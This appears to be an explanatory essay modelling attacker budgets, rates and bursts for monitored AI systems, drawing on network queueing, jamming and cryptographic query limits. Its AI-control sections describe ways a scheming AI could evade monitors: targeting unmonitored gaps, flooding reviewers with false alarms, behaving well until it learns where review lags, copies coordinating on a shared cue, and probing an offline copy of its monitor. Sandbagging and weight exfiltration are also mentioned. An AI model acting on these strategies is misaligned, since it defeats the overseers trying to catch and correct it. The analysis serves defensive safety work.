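# Attacker budgets and rates in AI control and monitoring

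## What are an attacker's budget and rate when the attacker is a monitored AI?

AI control is the study of how to get useful work out of an AI system safely even if that system is working against the people who run it. The main worry is scheming, in which a system pursues a goal while hiding it from people. Training and testing may fail to reveal such a goal, so control researchers assume the system has one and ask how much harm the surrounding safeguards would still prevent. One common safeguard is a trusted monitor, a second, usually weaker model that operators trust not to cooperate with the system it watches. The monitor scores the system's actions for suspicion, and people investigate some of the suspicious ones.

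The safety of a monitored AI depends on how good the monitor is and on how many harmful actions the AI will try, how fast, and when. Network engineers, cryptographers and arms inspectors all make assumptions about these aspects of their opponents' behavior. Assumptions about a monitored AI often go unstated, and people tend to use the same words for several different ones.

### A coding agent and its monitor

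Anthropic runs an arrangement like this on its own staff's use of AI. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other work in which the model ran commands and edited files by itself, sometimes on tasks lasting hours or a day. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, read much of this traffic afterward and flagged around 1% of it. A second automated stage filtered out common false positives, and researchers then reviewed on the order of 50 trajectories (records of whole runs) a week. The number was still about 50 in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's next report. By then, staff were also making heavy use of Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

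A smaller, invented case makes the calculations easier. One coding agent takes 10,000 actions a week for 20 weeks, and it could do harm with any of them. The table lists the quantities that describe the contest between this agent and its monitor.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | opportunities | occasions on which the watched system could take a harmful action, in total | 200,000 |
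| k | budget | the greatest number of harmful attempts that evaluators assume the attacker will make in total | 5 |
| r | rate | harmful attempts per opportunity or per unit of time; over a whole deployment, k/N | one per 40,000 actions, or one every four weeks |
| b | burst | the number of attempts allowed at once on top of the long-run rate | 2 |
| d | catch probability | the chance that the safeguards detect a single harmful attempt | 0.2 |
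| f | false-alarm rate | the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags | 1% |
| A | audit capacity | the number of actions that people or stronger tools can examine closely in a given period | 50 a week |
| L | response delay | the time between a harmful action and the moment operators stop the system | zero |
| h | successes needed | the number of uncaught harmful actions that a given harm requires | depends on the harm |

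The catch probability depends on both the monitor and the human reviewers. The agent's harmless actions set off about 100 false alarms a week, and reviewers can examine 50 actions a week. If they pick flags at random, they read each one with a probability of about 0.5. If the monitor flags 40% of harmful actions, the chance of catching one is then about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, provided that the reviewer recognises it as harmful. This is half the detection rate measured on the monitor alone. Reading the highest-scoring flags first should do better than picking at random.

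A flag counts towards d only if people recognise the flagged action as dangerous, and they may not. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some kinds of misbehaviour, so detecting a dangerous action would help only if it stood out from the tolerated kind.

Anthropic's 1% is the share of all monitored traffic that is flagged. It is close to the false-alarm rate f only if nearly all of that traffic is harmless, which is probably true here but is an assumption.

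Counting opportunities requires a choice of unit. OpenAI warns in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so N grows with the length of each task as well as the number of tasks. OpenAI also found that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved, so one attempt may span many actions. Evaluators therefore need to count attempts and opportunities in the same unit and measure d for that unit. If each attempt takes thirty actions, for example, a catch probability measured per action can't be used as the probability of catching an attempt.

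The number of successes needed varies widely between harms. A model that copies its own weights to an outside computer may need to succeed only once. Diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly underperforms across a field of safety research, would take many small successes. Anthropic rates each of its risk pathways partly by how often the misaligned actions would have to occur, which is a rough verbal version of h.

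### Why evaluators need a number of attempts

Estimating total damage from a catch probability requires assuming a number of attempts. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability d = 0.2, an attacker that tries once escapes detection 80% of the time. An attacker that tries twenty times will almost certainly be caught, though perhaps after doing a lot of harm. The same monitor can therefore look useless or excellent depending on how many attempts the evaluator assumes.

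Guidance on reporting leaves the number out. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, ask developers to state what fraction of known bad behaviours an AI monitor flags and how often it raises false alarms. Those are the monitor's contribution to d, and f. Their list of items on monitoring has no entry for how many attempts the developer expects the monitor to face. (They also use "opportunity" more loosely, for the whole question of whether a model could get the chance to do harm undetected. Here it is only a count of occasions.)

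Anthropic's method could take the number of attempts into account. The company assesses separately how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely such attempts are to succeed. Its August report, as thezvi quotes it, factors risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. The number of attempts affects the last two factors, since more attempts can do more harm but also give monitors more chances to notice. An evaluator who assumes a different number of attempts for each of these factors will get a product that doesn't correspond to any attacker.

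### Budget, rate, burst and choice of moment

Assuming that the attacker makes five attempts leaves open how the attempts are spread over time and who chooses the occasions. Both matter as much as the number of attempts.

A total budget limits only the number of attempts. With k = 5, the coding agent could make all five in the first hour or save them for the last week.

A long-run rate limits how often the agent can make attempts, but not how many it can make in total. One attempt every four weeks comes to five over the 20-week deployment, which matches the budget. Over a two-year deployment, the same rate allows 26 attempts, while the budget still allows five. Anyone applying a result from a short test to a long deployment has to decide whether the budget k or the rate r stays fixed, and that choice can easily matter more than the monitor's measured accuracy.

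The burst allowance limits how closely attempts can bunch together. In any stretch of t weeks, an attacker with rate r and burst b can make at most b + rt attempts. If r is one attempt per four weeks and b is 2, the attacker can make two attempts at once and up to three in any four weeks. Over the full 20 weeks it could make seven, so a total budget of five would still be the tighter limit. Bunching matters most when operators respond slowly, because the attacker can make more attempts before anyone stops it.

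The assumption evaluators most often make without noticing is about when the attacker strikes. An attacker might choose opportunities at random, or it might pick the ones where it expects not to be watched. Suppose the coding agent's safeguards catch 40% of attempts on half of its opportunities and none on the other half, so that the average catch probability, d, is still 0.2. Five attempts at random moments all escape detection with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. If the agent knows which half is unwatched and makes all five attempts there, they are certain to escape detection, even though the budget, rate and average catch probability are the same.

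Monitoring coverage is uneven in practice. One of the monitors in Anthropic's April report covered a quarter of the tool-using exchanges from the most common agent software but only 0.2% of other internal tool-using traffic. The company acknowledged that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps. But it argued that the missing coverage was "probably more similar to a fixed reduction in classifier recall" than to a hole that Mythos Preview would reliably exploit, since the model seemed unaware of where the gaps were. This argument treats the timing of the model's attacks as effectively random with respect to coverage. That may well have been right for Mythos Preview, but it depends on the model's awareness of the gaps, so it would need checking again for the next model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an expansion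 of offline monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its frontier models, which leaves a well-informed attacker less unmonitored activity to choose from.

### Two basic formulas

Assume now that every attempt has the same catch probability d, that the attempts are independent, and that operators stop the system for good at the first catch. Each attempt escapes with probability 1 − d. Independence allows multiplication, so the chance that k attempts all go uncaught is

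(1 − d)^k.

For the expected number of successes, count an attempt as a success if it goes uncaught. The first attempt succeeds with probability 1 − d. The second one happens only if the first escaped, and then it has to escape as well, so it succeeds with probability (1 − d)^2. In general the attempt numbered i succeeds with probability (1 − d)^i. Adding these up from 1 to k gives a geometric series, whose sum is

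(1 − d)(1 − (1 − d)^k) / d.

With d = 0.2 and k = 5, the terms are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, 0.41 and 0.328, which add up to about 2.7. With no limit on k, (1 − d)^k shrinks to zero and the formula becomes (1 − d)/d, which is 4. The result is 4 because, if each attempt has a one-in-five chance of being the last, the attacker makes five attempts on average and all but the final one succeed.

| Budget k | Chance that all k go uncaught | Expected successes |
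|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11% | 3.6 |
| 20 | 1% | 3.95 |
| no limit | 0 | 4 |

In the table, going from five attempts to unlimited attempts raises the expected number of successes by only 1.3, from 2.7 to 4, because operators stop the attacker at the first catch, long before a large budget runs out. Both figures assume that attempts are independent and that the stop is immediate. The true number can be far higher if the monitor keeps missing the same trick or if operators take a day to react.

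The number of successes also varies widely around the average. With five attempts at d = 0.2, the agent has a 20% chance of being caught on the first try and achieving nothing, and a 33% chance of getting all five through, which is the most likely result. For a harm that needs several successes, the probability of reaching that number is therefore more useful than the average. Under the same assumptions, an attacker reaches h successes with probability (1 − d)^h if its budget is at least h, and zero otherwise. If a harm takes five uncaught actions, an evaluator who assumes k = 4 would report no risk, even though an attacker with k = 5 has a 33% chance of causing it.

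### An assumed number of attempts in practice

Anthropic's case for its monitoring depends on the attacker trying more than once. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the August version of the argument: a model that takes harmful actions will probably make several attempts, many of them will be monitored, the monitors will detect at least one, and staff will then limit the harm. The argument covers reversible harms from internal use and leaves out diffuse sandbagging. Its strength depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of detection (d = 0.2), the chance of detecting at least one rises to 89% over ten attempts.

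The April report from Anthropic gives a calculation for that step. Suppose a model attacks with probability p, independently, at each of n good opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n. Even then, a model aiming for exactly one attack would fail, by making either none or at least two, with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1), which is about 56% for n = 3 and approaches 63% as n grows. (The printed formula lacks the leading "1 −", but the report's numbers are right.)

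However, the 63% includes deployments with no attack, where a monitor has nothing to catch. For large n, 37% of deployments have no attack and 26% have two or more, so only about 42% of deployments with at least one attack have a second. The model would have to average more than about 1.26 attacks per deployment before a second attack became more likely than not, given a first. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to tune its attack probability perfectly, which seems fair. But a model that errs on the low side would usually attack just once in the deployments where it attacks at all.

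## How do network models limit an opponent's traffic over time?

The limit on the coding agent's attempts, at most b + rt in any t weeks, comes from network engineering. Cruz (1991), in *A calculus for network delay. I. Network elements in isolation*, set out to bound how long data could wait in a packet network and how much memory the network would need to hold it. Cruz used no probabilities. The only assumption was that each user's stream of data kept within a limit on its burstiness. In any interval of length t, the stream could carry at most

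rt + b

units of data. (Engineers usually write ρ and σ for r and b.) A guarantee proved this way holds for every stream within the limit, including one that an enemy designs.

The limit is useful because it caps the length of a queue. Suppose a server processes a stream at a constant rate r. Kordi Boroujeny, Mark and Ephraim note in *Stochastic Traffic Regulator for End-to-End Network Delay Guarantees* that the backlog never exceeds b if and only if the stream keeps to the limit. Human reviewers work through a queue in much the same way. If they read 50 flags a week, and flags arrive at no more than 50 a week plus a burst of 20, at most 20 flags are ever waiting. The coding agent's monitor raises about 100 false alarms a week, so the reviewers' backlog would grow by about 50 a week regardless of the burst allowance.

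### Leaky buckets and windows

Borodin and colleagues generalised Cruz's idea into adversarial queueing theory, as Liang and Modiano (2017) recount in *Network Utility Maximization in Adversarial Environments*. In this theory, an imaginary adversary chooses when and where packets enter the network and which route they take. Without a limit, it could swamp any network, so theorists cap the number of packets it can send over any one link.

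A leaky-bucket adversary can inject at most r|I| + b packets in any time interval I of length |I|. *Stability of Adversarial Routing with Feedback* (Chlebus, Cholvi and Kowalski, 2018) describes this cap as a bucket that holds up to b tokens. Each time step adds r of a token, anything above b spills over, and each packet uses one whole token. An adversary that waits can fill the bucket and then use all the tokens at once.

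A window adversary can inject at most rw packets in any w consecutive steps. With r = 0.1 and w = 100, it could inject ten packets in one step and then none for the next 99.

For an attacker that needs only a few successes, the burst allowance can matter far more than the rate. With r = 0.1 over 100 steps, a leaky-bucket adversary with b = 1 can inject 11 packets, and one with b = 50 can inject 60. Over 10,000 steps, the totals are 1,001 and 1,050. The average rate over a long deployment therefore barely distinguishes the two, but the adversary with b = 50 can make 50 attempts before anyone reacts to the first attempt. An attacker can make at most b + rL attempts during a response delay of L. For the coding agent, with b = 2 and a delay of one week, this limit is 2.25, so it can make two attempts, both within the burst allowance.

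Kuzmanovic and Knightly showed in 2003 that an attacker could cripple connections that use TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, by timing short bursts of traffic to hit senders as they retried after a timeout. The attacker's average rate stayed low enough to evade defences that detected heavy traffic, so limiting the average rate was not an effective defence.

The window cap and the leaky-bucket cap are closely related. A window adversary always satisfies a leaky-bucket cap with the same rate and b = rw. A leaky-bucket adversary also satisfies a window cap if the window cap has a higher rate and a long enough window to allow for the burst. For example, an adversary with r = 0.1 and b = 50 never sends more than 100 packets in 500 steps, which is a window rate of 0.2. Anantharamu, Chlebus and Rokicki (2013), in *Adversarial Multiple Access Channels with Individual Injection Rates*,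 credit Rosén with proving the two models equivalent at rates below 1, where 1 means as much traffic as the channel can carry. At exactly 1, the rate cannot be raised, and the window adversary is strictly weaker. Specifying a cap therefore requires a window length or a burst allowance as well as a rate.

### Safe rates and surprising failures

Theorists call a system stable if the number of waiting packets never exceeds some fixed bound. *Running in Circles* (2014) points out that a single queue that sends out one packet per step never holds more than w packets against a window adversary with rate 1. The paper compares this with random arrivals, where either zero or two packets arrive at each step with equal probability. The average is still one packet per step, but this queue is unstable because its length fluctuates randomly and eventually exceeds any bound. So a hostile sender with a cap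 on bunching can be easier to handle than an innocent one with the same average rate and no cap.

Traffic is harder to handle when devices share a channel. Under binary exponential backoff, the rule on which Ethernet was built, devices send messages over one channel without arranging turns. If two transmit in the same step, both messages fail, and each device halves its chance of sending in each later step. *A Survey on Adversarial Contention Resolution* (Banicescu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports a result by Bender and colleagues for a window adversary that can inject n messages per window. Backoff is stable at a rate of some constant divided by log n, but unstable once the rate reaches the order of log log n / log n. Both expressions shrink toward zero as n grows, so backoff can become unstable at a small fraction of the one message per step that the channel could in principle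 carry.

The survey sketches the argument for a close variant of the rule, in which a message sends with probability 1/i in its i-th step. The adversary opens the window with a burst of n/2 messages. In step i, the expected number of transmissions from this burst is (n/2)/i, which stays above (ln n)/2 for the first n/ln n steps. A step succeeds only if exactly one message is sent, which almost never happens with that many expected transmissions. Meanwhile the adversary injects the other n/2 messages at a slow, steady pace. These would get through quickly on their own, but the burst delays them, and they accumulate until they alone cause enough collisions to keep the channel mostly blocked. Clearing all the messages takes longer than the window, so the backlog grows with each window.

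If messages arrive at random and each one backs off independently, no backoff rule is stable at any positive rate. Aldous conjectured this in 1987, and *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* (Goldberg and Lapinskas, 2026) proved it. Safe rates still exist for window adversaries because their arrivals are capped in every window, while random arrivals eventually produce bursts of every size. The original Ethernet avoided the problem by having devices give up on a message after 16 collisions and by limiting the channel to 1,024 competing queues. Håstad, Leighton and Rogoff showed that with a fixed number of queues, polynomial backoff, which reduces the sending probability more gently than exponential backoff, is stable at every rate below 1.

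Whether a network is stable also depends on the order in which it handles packets. Serving them first in, first out is safe for a single queue, but Bhattacharjee and Goel proved that in larger networks it can be unstable at arbitrarily low rates. *A new queueing strategy for the Adversarial Queueing Theory* (Hilker and Schommer, 2008) cites this result as a reason to look for alternatives. Serving whichever packet has been in the system longest is stable on every network at every rate below 1. Lotker and colleagues showed, as summarised by Anantharamu and colleagues, that any rule that never leaves a link idle while packets wait for it is stable if the rate is low enough, and how low depends on the longest route. Each network therefore has a safe rate for first in, first out, but no single rate is safe for all networks.

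I would be wary, for the same reason, of calling any rate of harmful attempts by an AI low in itself.

 One attempt per 40,000 actions may be tolerable with one monitor, review queue and response time, and dangerous with another.

### Limits on each sender and limits on the total

A cap can apply to each sender separately or to all of them together. Anantharamu and colleagues compare the two for stations that share a channel. Under a total cap, the adversary can inject up to rw packets per window, divided among the stations in any way. Under individual caps, each station has a fixed share of the window, and the shares add up to no more than w. Individual caps restrict the adversary more because it can't move one station's allowance to another.

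When the channel is fully loaded and has four or more stations, no deterministic algorithm of the type studied can guarantee a maximum waiting time if only the total traffic is capped, but some can if each station has its own cap. Because each station's share is fixed, the stations can gradually learn how to divide the channel. They start by assuming that every share is zero and raise an estimate only when a station receives more packets than its estimate allows.

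Companies run many copies of one model, so evaluators must also choose whether a limit applies to each copy or to all of them together. Suppose 1,000 copies of the coding agent run at once. If each copy has a burst of two and a rate of one attempt every four weeks, the copies together can make 2,000 attempts in the first hour and 7,000 over 20 weeks. If all the copies share a budget of five, the attacker gets five attempts and can choose which copies make them. A test on a single copy with k = 5 could represent either a budget of five per copy, which allows 5,000 attempts in total, or a budget of five shared by all the copies.

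How operators respond to a catch matters just as much. If each of the 1,000 copies makes one attempt, with d = 0.2, and a catch stops only the copy responsible, 800 attempts succeed on average. If the attempts come one at a time and the first catch stops every copy, the average is about 4. But if all the copies act within the same hour, before anyone can respond, the average is 800 under either policy. Copies of one model might act together without communicating, since they share weights and could react the same way to a cue such as a date. Treating their attempts as independent would then be a mistake.

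### Opponents without a window cap

Some models drop the window cap. Liang and Modiano consider a network operator who wants to keep the network useful and its queues short, and they compare the operator's decisions with those of an "oracle" that knows the future. They prove that an unconstrained adversary can always make either the loss of usefulness or the total queue grow in proportion to time. In their proof, which uses two users, the adversary creates ordinary conditions for the first half of the period and watches the queues. It then cuts off the user with the longer queue and gives the other plenty of capacity for the second half, a change the oracle would have foreseen. A scheming AI could follow a similar plan by behaving well early in a deployment while it learned where reviewers were falling behind.

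Liang and Modiano replace the window cap with a budget V for the whole period, defined as the longest total queue that even the oracle would have. The operator can keep both losses growing more slowly than time if and only if V also grows more slowly than time. This result bears on whether evaluators should hold the budget or the rate of attempts fixed when they extrapolate to a longer deployment. The average harm per week shrinks over time if the budget is fixed, but it may not shrink if the rate is fixed. A low weekly average is also less reassuring when the harm is irreversible.

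Research on jamming, in which an attacker blocks a channel by transmitting noise, uses a similar window cap. Banicescu and colleagues describe a model by Awerbuch and colleagues in which the jammer can block up to a fixed share of any sufficiently long stretch of steps. If the share is 90% and the shortest such stretch is 100 steps, the jammer can block 90 steps in a row but must then leave ten free. The jammer also knows everything the honest devices did in earlier steps, but the devices can still get messages through in a constant fraction of the unjammed steps by adjusting how often they send based on whether the channel is idle.

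The survey gives two reasons to expect such restraint. A jammer may have limited power, and heavy jamming can reveal both the attack and the attacker's location. Fear of exposure might also restrain a scheming AI, but a jammer that doesn't mind being found can block every step.

Resource-competitive analysis drops the cap and compares what each side spends during an attack. *A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense* (2012) measures performance relative to the attacker's spending. The defender spends little when there is no attack and more as the attacker spends more, so what matters is how fast the defender's spending rises. In *Making Evildoers Pay* (2012), which concerns broadcasting to wireless sensors under jamming, each sensor's spending grows with the cube root of the attacker's, plus a term that depends on the size of the network. Ignoring that term and constant factors, each sensor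 spends about 100 units when the attacker spends 1,000,000. The defence in *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019), against an attacker who poses as many participants, is less favourable to the defenders, because the honest participants' total spending grows in proportion to the attacker's spending plus the number of honest newcomers.

Human review of an AI's actions may have a worse exchange rate than either. Suppose the coding agent takes an extra 100 actions a week, 1% of its activity, that are harmless but suspicious enough to be flagged. The flags double to 200 but reviewers still read 50, so the probability of catching an attempt falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Unless the surge in flags alarms someone, the agent has halved its risk per attempt with very little extra activity.

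### Why networks can rely on these limits

A network operator can enforce Cruz's limit rather than trust senders to respect it. In the usual arrangement, which Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues describe, the network admits a new stream only if it has room for the declared rate and burst, and a regulator at the network's edge then holds the stream to them. A regulator called a policer drops excess packets or marks them as low priority, while one called a shaper delays them. For example, if the workload is five packets above b, a shaper with r = 0.1 holds the next packet for 50 steps. However, the guaranteed worst-case bounds on delay tend to be very loose, so an operator who relies on them leaves much of the network's capacity unused.

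The regulator can enforce the limit because it counts every packet and doesn't need to identify the hostile ones. Nobody can put a regulator between a jammer and the radio channel, so a cap on jamming remains an assumption about the jammer. Harmful attempts by an AI are hard to cap because operators can count its actions but can't reliably tell which are harmful. A limit of 10,000 actions a week would still allow 10,000 harmful ones.

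## How does cryptography count an attacker's tries?

Cryptographers can set useful limits without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They count every block of data encrypted under a key, or every wrong guess at a password, and design the system so that each one adds almost nothing to an attacker's chance of success. Limiting the total number of blocks or guesses then limits that chance, however cleverly the attacker uses them.

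### Bounds that cover every strategy

Security proofs were traditionally asymptotic. They showed that an attacker's chance of success shrinks toward zero as keys get longer, but not how long a key has to be. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) worked out explicit numbers for common methods of encryption. A concrete-security bound has the form "any attacker that runs for at most time T and makes at most Q queries has an advantage of at most ε". A query is a request to the system under attack, such as asking it to encrypt a message the attacker chose.

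In a typical definition of advantage, the attacker faces either the real cipher or an ideal random one and has to work out which. Its advantage is the probability that it answers "real" when facing the real cipher, minus the probability that it does so when facing the ideal one. An attacker that guesses by coin flip has an advantage of zero. The bound covers every attacker within the limits, including those that study each response before choosing the next query or use methods nobody has thought of yet.

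A limit on queries isn't enough without a limit on running time. DES, an old US encryption standard, has 56-bit keys. An attacker can ask for the encryption of a block or two and then try all 2^56 keys on its own computers without making any more queries.

### The birthday bound

DES is a block cipher, so it encrypts data in blocks of a fixed length, n bits. CBC mode, a popular way of encrypting longer messages, combines each block of text with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. The encrypted blocks look random, but if two of them are identical, an attacker can work out the difference between the two original blocks of text.

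Q encrypted blocks form Q(Q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of about 1/2^n. Adding up these probabilities shows that the chance of any match is at most

Q^2 / 2^(n+1).

This is called the birthday bound, because the same counting of pairs explains why a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday.

Suppose Q is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion blocks. With 64-bit blocks, as in DES, the bound is 2^64/2^65, or one half, after 34 gigabytes of data. (The actual chance of a match is about 39%.) For an attacker with the same budget, 128-bit blocks, as in the newer standard AES, lower the bound to 2^64/2^129 = 2^−65, or about one in 37 billion billion.

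Defenders can also choose a tolerable risk and calculate how many blocks they can encrypt under one key. To keep the bound below one in a million with 64-bit blocks, they would have to change the key after about six million blocks. Changing keys works because an attacker learns nothing useful from matches between blocks encrypted under different keys. If the defender splits the 2^32 blocks evenly among 1,024 keys, the total risk falls from one half to one in 2,048.

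The bound grows with the square of Q because each new block can match any of the earlier ones. The formulas for the coding agent don't include this kind of growth, since they assume a constant catch probability d. If an AI learned something about its monitor from every action, it could gain more from its thousandth action than from its first, and those formulas would understate the risk.

### Online and offline guessing

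A random six-digit PIN has a million possible values. If a server locks the account after 100 wrong guesses, an attacker has at most a 100 in 1,000,000 chance of finding the PIN, or one in 10,000. All PINs are equally likely, so no choice of guesses does better.

In online guessing, every guess goes through a server that counts it. Offline guessing becomes possible when an attacker steals the server's stored data. A careful server stores only a hash of each PIN, which is easy to compute from the PIN but hard to reverse. The attacker can still hash every possible PIN and look for a match, limited only by computing power. At a billion hashes a second, trying all million PINs takes a millisecond. A deliberately slow hash that takes a tenth of a second would stretch this to 28 hours on one processor, which is still too short to be safe.

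The US standards agency NIST has rules for both kinds of guessing. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its current guidelines on digital identity, requires operators to limit failed attempts on each account and to store passwords with a hash that makes each guess take more computation. The earlier edition had an upper limit of 100 failed attempts, according to ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), in which a user asked the internet registry to stop locking accounts after five. Under the current rules, requesting a new short one-time code must not reset the count of failures, since an attacker could otherwise keep requesting codes and guess forever.

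The form of the limit makes a large difference. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, allows up to 100 failed attempts per hour on an account in *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*. NIST's rule for short codes limits consecutive failures, so an attacker might get a new set of tries each time the real owner logs in. The table applies different limits to a fixed random PIN, assuming the attacker never repeats a guess.

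| Limit on wrong guesses | Guesses possible in a year | Chance of finding the PIN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in total | 100 | 0.01% |
| 100 in a row, with the count reset by the owner's daily login | about 36,000 | 3.6% |
| 100 an hour | 876,000 | 88% |
| none (offline) | all 1,000,000 | 100% |

These limits also apply to each account separately, so an attacker that makes 100 guesses on each of 10,000 accounts can expect to get into one of them.

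The one-in-10,000 figure depends on the PIN being random. If people choose their own, an attacker will start with the popular ones. NIST therefore requires operators to reject common passwords. The blocklist should cover the passwords an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit on attempts, and a much longer list adds little.

Low limits on wrong guesses let an attacker lock out an account's owner by guessing wrong on purpose. The user who wrote to ARIN suggested reducing this problem with puzzles to tell people from bots, or with longer waits after each failure. Stopping an AI at the first flag would be even more disruptive. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the coding agent would complete only about 100 harmless actions, on average, before a false alarm stopped it.

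A scheming AI that could run a copy of its monitor would be like the offline guesser. It could learn which actions look suspicious without making any attempt that operators could count. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the AI from accessing the monitor and its scores.

### A signing key with a limited number of uses

In April 2026, NIST proposed trading a very large limit for a much smaller one in SLH-DSA, a digital signature scheme that it standardised in 2024 and that should withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a device check, for example, that a software update really comes from its maker.

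Fluhrer and Dang (2024), in *Smaller Sphincs+*, explain why schemes of this type need a limit on the number of signatures per key. The signer has a large but finite stock of secret values, and each signature reveals a few of them. After enough signatures, an attacker can search for a new message whose signature needs only values already revealed, and then forge that signature. NIST had asked designers for full security up to 2^64 signatures per key, or about 18 billion billion.

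Hardly anyone needs so many signatures. The internet company Cloudflare reported handling 46 million requests per second in 2023. John Mattsson of Ericsson calculated that signing every request at that rate for 90 days, the usual life of a website's certificate, would take about 2^48 signatures. He was replying to Dang (2025), in *NIST requests feedback on additional SLH-DSA(Sphincs+) parameter set(s) for standardization*.

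The draft standard, SP 800-230, adds six versions of SLH-DSA for signing software, firmware and certificates. Moody and Dang (2026), in *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases*, announced a strict limit of 2^24 signatures per key, or about 16.8 million, and ruled out general-purpose use. In return, signatures are smaller and devices can check them faster. Dang (2025), in *Smaller SLH-DSA*, reported that signatures in the smallest version then planned take up 3,856 bytes, compared with 7,856 for the smallest in the existing standard. Checking one takes 311 hash computations instead of about 2,200, but signing takes 664 times as many hash computations.

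The limit of 2^24 signatures comes from calculating a forger's chance of success. This version has 2^22 groups of secret values, and each group contains six sets of 2^24 values. To sign a message, the signer uses a hash to pick one group and reveals one value from each of its six sets. After 2^24 signatures, the signer has used each group four times on average. In a group used four times, the chance that a forger's message needs an already revealed value is about 4/2^24, or 2^−22, for one set and 2^−132 for all six. Some groups are used more than four times, which raises the overall chance to about 2^−128. A forger would therefore have to try about 2^128 messages, which is called 128 bits of security.

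### What happens when a signer exceeds the limit

Security declines gradually beyond the limit. Dang calculated that this version would still have 112 bits of security after 2^27.25 signatures, about 9.5 times the limit. By contrast, using a one-time signature scheme's key even twice can make forgery easy.

How fast security falls depends on the design. Fluhrer and Dang compared versions designed for 2^20 signatures. One with 5,616-byte signatures falls to 112 bits of security after about 3.8 million signatures. Another, with signatures only 3% larger, falls to that level after about 16.8 million. Both meet the same specification if the signer respects the limit, so the difference matters only if the signer might exceed it by mistake.

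Fluhrer and Dang thought that users exceeding 2^64 signatures was an academic possibility, but that they might plausibly exceed a much smaller limit. When Dang asked for feedback in March 2025, he said that NIST generally favoured versions whose security declines slowly under moderate overuse. That September, he gave the higher risk from misuse as one reason for not planning a version limited to 2^16 signatures.

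Some people who would use the scheme thought this was too cautious. Jade Philipoom of OpenTitan, a project that designs security chips, replied to Dang that extra protection against overuse would take up scarce storage and slow down every boot. With the version she preferred, a signer could exceed the limit ninefold and keep 112 bits of security, and doing so would probably take over a decade of continuous signing. Ericsson argued in the same discussion that exceeding a limit would count as a security incident anyway, so there was little value in making security decline gradually past that point.

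By October, Ericsson was worried about accidents, and Mattsson (2025) warned in *SPHINCS+ Smaller Parameter Sets* that a software bug could set off runaway signing and use up all 2^24 signatures. On Dang's illustrative assumption of 13.8 seconds per signature, this would take 7.3 years. Chris Fenner of Google, replying to Mattsson, estimated that a machine with eight high-end graphics processors could reach the limit in 3.5 days, and that the scheme's security would fall below 112 bits in 34 days. Fenner didn't think the scheme should have to survive such use, and his colleague Sophie Schmieg pointed out that the keys would normally be kept in much slower security hardware. Mattsson agreed that 2^24 would probably be enough if that hardware also limited the signing rate.

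A limit on the signing rate can enforce a limit on total signatures if the key has a fixed lifetime. For a key that lasts ten years, a limit of 2^24 signatures allows about 4,600 a day. Faster signing makes the same limit harder to guarantee. Ericsson's *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD (Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets)* (2026) raise this point about caching, which speeds up signing and so could affect whether a user stays within the limit. The draft permits caching because it doesn't weaken the algorithm itself.

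The draft makes users responsible for staying within the limit. Comments closed on 12 June 2026, and NIST's project page *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), last updated on 5 August 2026, still listed SP 800-230 as a draft. The limit is too low for some users. *SLH-DSA non-standard chain lengths* (conduition, 2026) describes a protocol that needs 2^40 signatures per key.

The signer can keep to this limit because it applies to the signer's own actions. Nobody can limit how many forgeries an attacker tries on its own computers, so the designers limit the material available to the attacker and make the remaining search too long to complete.

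### Limits on an attacker over time

Cryptographers have also studied attackers that keep working for years. Ostrovsky and Yung introduced the mobile adversary in 1991. It can break into at most m computers in any one period, but it can move to different ones in the next and may eventually break into them all.

Suppose five servers each hold a share of a secret, any three shares reveal it, and an attacker can control two servers a week. If the shares never changed, the attacker would have enough by the second week. The servers therefore refresh their shares every week. In a common scheme, the shares are points on a random curve and the secret is the curve's height at zero. To refresh them, the servers jointly add a second random curve whose height at zero is zero, which changes every share but not the secret. They then erase their old shares. Two shares from last week and two from this week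 lie on different curves, so combining them doesn't reveal the secret.

The assumption that an attacker can take at most two servers a week may be wrong, and an attacker that takes three in the same week gets the secret permanently. But defenders choose how long a period lasts. If they refreshed daily, the attacker would have to break into three servers within a day. Defenders also need a way to remove intruders, such as reinstalling each server's software, or the attacker could keep the servers it has and add more.

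The bounded retrieval model, which cryptographers developed in the mid-2000s, limits how much data an attacker can extract. The defender makes the secret key very large and assumes that spyware can send out only part of it before someone notices or the key changes. The formal limit applies to total data, and a daily limit can enforce it, as with signing keys. Limits on copying model weights out of a data centre rely on a similar idea.

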